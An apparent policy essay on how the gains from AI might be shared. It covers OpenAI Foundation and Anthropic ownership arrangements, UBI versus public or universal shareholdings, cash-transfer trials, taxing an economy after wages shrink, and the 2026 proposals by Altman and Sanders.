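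The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court settles any dispute over the agreement. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to act. The nonprofit's control comes from a special class of shares, which its own board may give up.

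These conditions protect the nonprofit's control much better than they protect anyone's income. Neither state set an amount that the Foundation must give away or a deadline for giving it. Critics doubt the control as well. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the special shares would leave the Foundation in control even if it sold its entire 26% stake. It could then control a company whose profits all went to other people.

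At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). But it had owned the new stake for only two months, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. Its shares are also harder to sell while they do not trade on a stock exchange, and Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year, citing safety (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, 2026).

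A private lawsuit achieved less than the attorneys general did. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued for $150 billion over its move away from its original structure, but a jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

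### Anthropic's founders give away shares and keep the votes

Anthropic's seven founders have each personally pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), after the company filed to go public on October 26. The pledges do not cover outside investors' shares. If the founders together owned 10% of the company, for example, they would give away 8% of it.

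Whether anyone could make Anthropic's founders pay depends on the form of their pledges. Many billionaires have joined the Giving Pledge, an unenforceable promise to donate more than half their wealth. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge, a separate scheme, sign a binding commitment to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. If Anthropic's founders have only stated an intention, a charity would have little basis for suing them. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that in California, even a promise to a particular charity becomes binding only if the charity or someone else has acted on it.

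The founders can also give away their shares without losing their votes. The seven of them own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects that majority, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Whoever receives the donated shares will therefore get money but almost no say in how Anthropic is run. The Windfall Clause has the same limit, since O'Keefe and colleagues chose not to address who should control advanced AI.

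### Four questions to ask of any promise

Four questions make a promise to share easier to judge: who can sue, who can amend it, what triggers payment, and who chooses the recipients. The answers differ a good deal across these three arrangements.

| | Windfall Clause, as proposed | OpenAI Foundation's stake | Anthropic founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | The distributor that signed the contract | Chiefly the attorneys general of Delaware and California | Probably nobody, unless the founders have made binding commitments |
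| Who can amend it? | The firm and the distributor, by agreement | The Foundation's board, with notice to California before the largest changes | Each founder, unless a contract prevents it |
| What triggers payment? | Annual profit above 0.1% of gross world product | The Foundation's decision to make a grant | A founder's decision to give, unless a contract sets a date |
| Who chooses the recipients? | The distributor, under rules in the contract | The Foundation's board | Each founder, unless the pledge names them |

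## Paying people an income or giving them ownership

Even if AI companies promise nothing, governments can tax them or take some of their shares, and then either pay citizens an income or make them owners. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most income after full automation.

| Arrangement | What people receive | What control they have over the capital |
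|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| UBI | A regular cash payment from the state | They elect politicians, who can tax and regulate companies operating in the country |
| Sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the state owns | Dividends or public services | The state also votes as a shareholder, and collects dividends wherever a company moves |
| Universal basic capital, which gives each person assets such as shares | Dividends on their own shares | They vote as shareholders themselves |

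Trammell and Ho go beyond the bottom row by imagining that each citizen gets some actual equipment with a "kill switch". People could turn off their machines, much as workers now stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly, and they use it mainly to show how far control could go.

The ranking is rough. A state fund with a tenth of a company's shares may change what the company does, but millions of people with a few shares each probably won't. Some shares also carry no vote.

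### Is an income easier to take away than an asset?

A government that no longer needs people's work might stop paying a universal basic income, while shareholders keep receiving dividends unless the company stops paying them or someone intervenes.

Trammell and Ho note that anyone worried about this could buy shares with their UBI, but they give reasons why the state might still buy them instead. People who grew up able to earn a living may save too little. Small investors can't buy into many private companies. And if a few people owned nearly all the machines, they might threaten everyone else's freedom. Each person who buys shares therefore protects others as well, but has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to buy.

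Saving from a UBI would also be slow. Someone who received $12,000 a year, saved a tenth of it and earned 5% a year would have about $40,000 after 20 years. That would yield about $2,000 a year, a sixth of what they would need to replace the UBI if it ended.

A stronger reply is that the state can also tax or seize shares. Alaska shows a milder version of the problem, because its oil-financed fund has protected the capital much better than the payments to residents. The fund holds more than $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 per resident, but it paid each resident only $1,000 in 2025, less than 1% of that amount. State politicians decide how much to pay out, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend.

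Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away quietly than a UBI, because the government would have to take something from every household. This difference matters most where elections still work and politicians are short of money. It would matter much less under a government that had nothing to fear from its people, because such a government could do away with either.

### What the cash trials tested

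OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, ran the largest American trial of unconditional cash. It paid $1,000 a month for three years to about 1,000 people aged 21 to 40, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000 people. According to People Matters, a human resources publication, the larger payment raised the average participating household's income by 40%.

Mureithi (2026) describes a trial of cash payments to people with low incomes in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes research and debate on basic income. Participants who got $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, or about 70 hours a year, which is less than two full-time weeks. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly,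 and some gains in wellbeing shrank after the first year.

These results are good evidence against the fear that most recipients would stop working, but that fear matters less if AI does most of the work anyway. The trial also couldn't test what happens when a whole country gets the money. A thousand recipients scattered among other tenants are unlikely to raise rents, and they could all look for a job when the payments ended.

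The trial also didn't require anyone to tax the economy. The payments of $1,000 a month came to about $36 million over three years. Paying the same amount to 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of current US GDP. No such trial can show whether voters would accept the taxes, or whether a government would still be making the payments in 30 years.

### How to tax an economy without wages

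In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what a government could tax as AI takes over work. Rich countries now raise most of their revenue by taxing wages, and some by taxing consumption. A wage tax can't raise more than the total paid in wages, so in the earlier example of an economy with an output of 1,000 and a labour share of 5%, even a 100% tax would raise only 50.

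In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, people do little paid work but still buy most of what the economy produces. They would rely mainly on taxing consumption at this stage, because someone who lives on dividends still spends them. A consumption tax also gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving, as long as the rate stays the same. Suppose you have $100 and can earn 10% by waiting a year. With a 25% sales tax, the money buys $80 of goods today or $88 next year, so waiting still gets you 10% more. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5%. Poorer people usually spend a larger share of their income, but if the government returns the revenue as an equal payment to everyone, the tax and payment together still favour them.

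They would also tax rents heavily, since the owners would have invested for a smaller return. But rent is hard to recognise. An AI company's fortune may be rent, or it may be the return on a large risk that happened to pay off.

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output, for instance to build more AI systems. A consumption tax would miss that share, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simple model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 10% a year, it would still grow by nearly 6% with the tax, and the revenue would grow with it.

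Korinek and Lockwood would save the popular taxes on robots and computing power for the second stage, because these taxes would discourage investment during the first. Until then, they would tax AI services only when consumers buy them.

Governments that compete for AI companies may keep these taxes low. This objection applies mainly to taxes on capital, since owners can send new investment elsewhere, as Trammell and Patel warned. A consumption tax is less vulnerable because buyers stay in the country. Public shareholdings also help, since a public fund would still receive dividends from a company that moved abroad, though a fund that owned only today's companies would get nothing from a new rival in another country.

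Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour acquiring stakes in companies early, through sovereign wealth funds or universal basic capital. Nobody knows which companies will succeed or how much wages will fall, and a broad set of shares would insure the public against both risks.

### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei would introduce a tax-funded UBI only as the last of several steps. Fortune (2026) reported that he first wants better data on job losses and incentives for companies to keep people employed. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him naming "universal capital accounts" as an alternative. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from his company Anthropic, lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing as possible answers to mass unemployment, and calls this "novel economic territory".

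Altman now prefers ownership stakes to cash alone and told The Atlantic this spring that society needed "a collective alignment around shared gains", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April. The company has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation, The Next Web (2026) noted in July. Altman wants other leading American AI developers to give 5% as well.

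President Trump likes the general idea. In June he spoke of giving the public pieces of the companies, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". The Free Press Journal reported that his administration has already taken stakes in other companies, including Intel and IBM. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks with OpenAI as very preliminary, and apparently no deal has followed. A deal would probably need Congress's approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*.

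A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18 would take ten times as much, through a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part, so that the public would get shares only in that part.

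A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could vote the fund's shares to block decisions it thought harmful. This power is the main difference from Altman's plan, which would not come close to giving the government control.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it has not done so. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. Even a more supportive Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact the bill.

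Germany's leaders are earlier in the same debate. According to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz was once wary of basic income but now thinks it deserves serious consideration, and his digital minister has suggested it could cushion the disruption from AI.

### A thousand dollars a year, or six

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5% yearly payout could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for 340 million people. The table applies the same 5% payout to smaller stakes. Its middle row assumes that every company covered by the bill gives a 5% stake, which is more than Altman has suggested, because his plan covers only AI developers.

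| Public stake | Value of the stake | Per person each year | If shares fall by a quarter | If the companies grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $6 | $5 | $63 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $103 | $77 | $1,029 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $772 | $10,294 |

A fall of a quarter is realistic, since the main index of American chip stocks lost that much in October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Tenfold growth is uncertain because today's share prices already include a good deal of expected growth, and profits have to rise a long way just to justify them. With tenfold growth, Sanders's fund would pay almost as much as the OpenResearch trial did. Without it, paying every American $1,000 a month at this rate would take a fund of about $82 trillion.

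The fund may not be able to pay even the $1,000 at first. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit. Profitable companies might also struggle to pay enough. If a company's market value is 30 times its annual profit, it could not keep paying 5% of that value in dividends, because its entire profit is only about 3.3% of it.

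Sanders's office also writes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies fell in value. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any loss, which would hurt people who had come to rely on its dividends.

### Should a government own what it regulates?

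Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would profit from new models while deciding whether to limit their release. Supporters can reply that the government already has such an interest, because federal corporate tax takes 21% of profits and the government still regulates the companies that pay it. That is a fair defence of holding a small stake in every company. A stake in OpenAI alone would be worse, because it would give officials a reason to favour one company over its rivals.

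Sanders proposes an independent commission that could use its votes to stop dangerous or unpopular projects. But the commission would be responsible for the largest payment most Americans received from AI, and blocking a profitable product would reduce that payment. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has the opposite worry. He called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

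*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This suspicion fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic stayed out of the plan to donate shares (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that 5% will not cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as promised.

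The shares would be worth the same whatever the company's motive for donating them, and Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund to bail out AI companies. Still, $6 a year per person would be a low price for gentler regulation. The public would do better to accept a donation only if it came with no promises about regulation.

The main objection to a 50% levy is that it would drive investment away. Analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The bill contains rules against moving abroad to avoid the tax. Its supporters also argue that a tax on existing shares can't discourage investments people have already made.

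But this works only if investors believe it will never happen again. A government that had once taken half of a successful industry would struggle to convince them, and future founders might start their companies abroad. Buying shares at market price, or accepting new ones in return for public land, electricity or research money, would frighten investors less, but it would cost the public more and build the fund more slowly.

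### People in other countries

An American fund would pay Americans, though many of the jobs at risk are in other countries. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people work in outsourced customer service and data processing. If an American company's AI replaced a call centre in Manila, the profits would go to the company's shareholders. Under Sanders's bill, the American public would own half the shares, but the Filipino workers would get nothing.

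Their government could tax AI services bought by local customers, wherever the seller is based. But the call centre's customers were mostly abroad, so the tax would recover little of the lost income. The government could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund buys foreign shares, but Norway had oil money to invest.

Sanders justifies his $7 trillion fund by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Most of humanity is not American, so his reasoning suggests sharing the payout among everyone alive, which would give each person about $43 a year.
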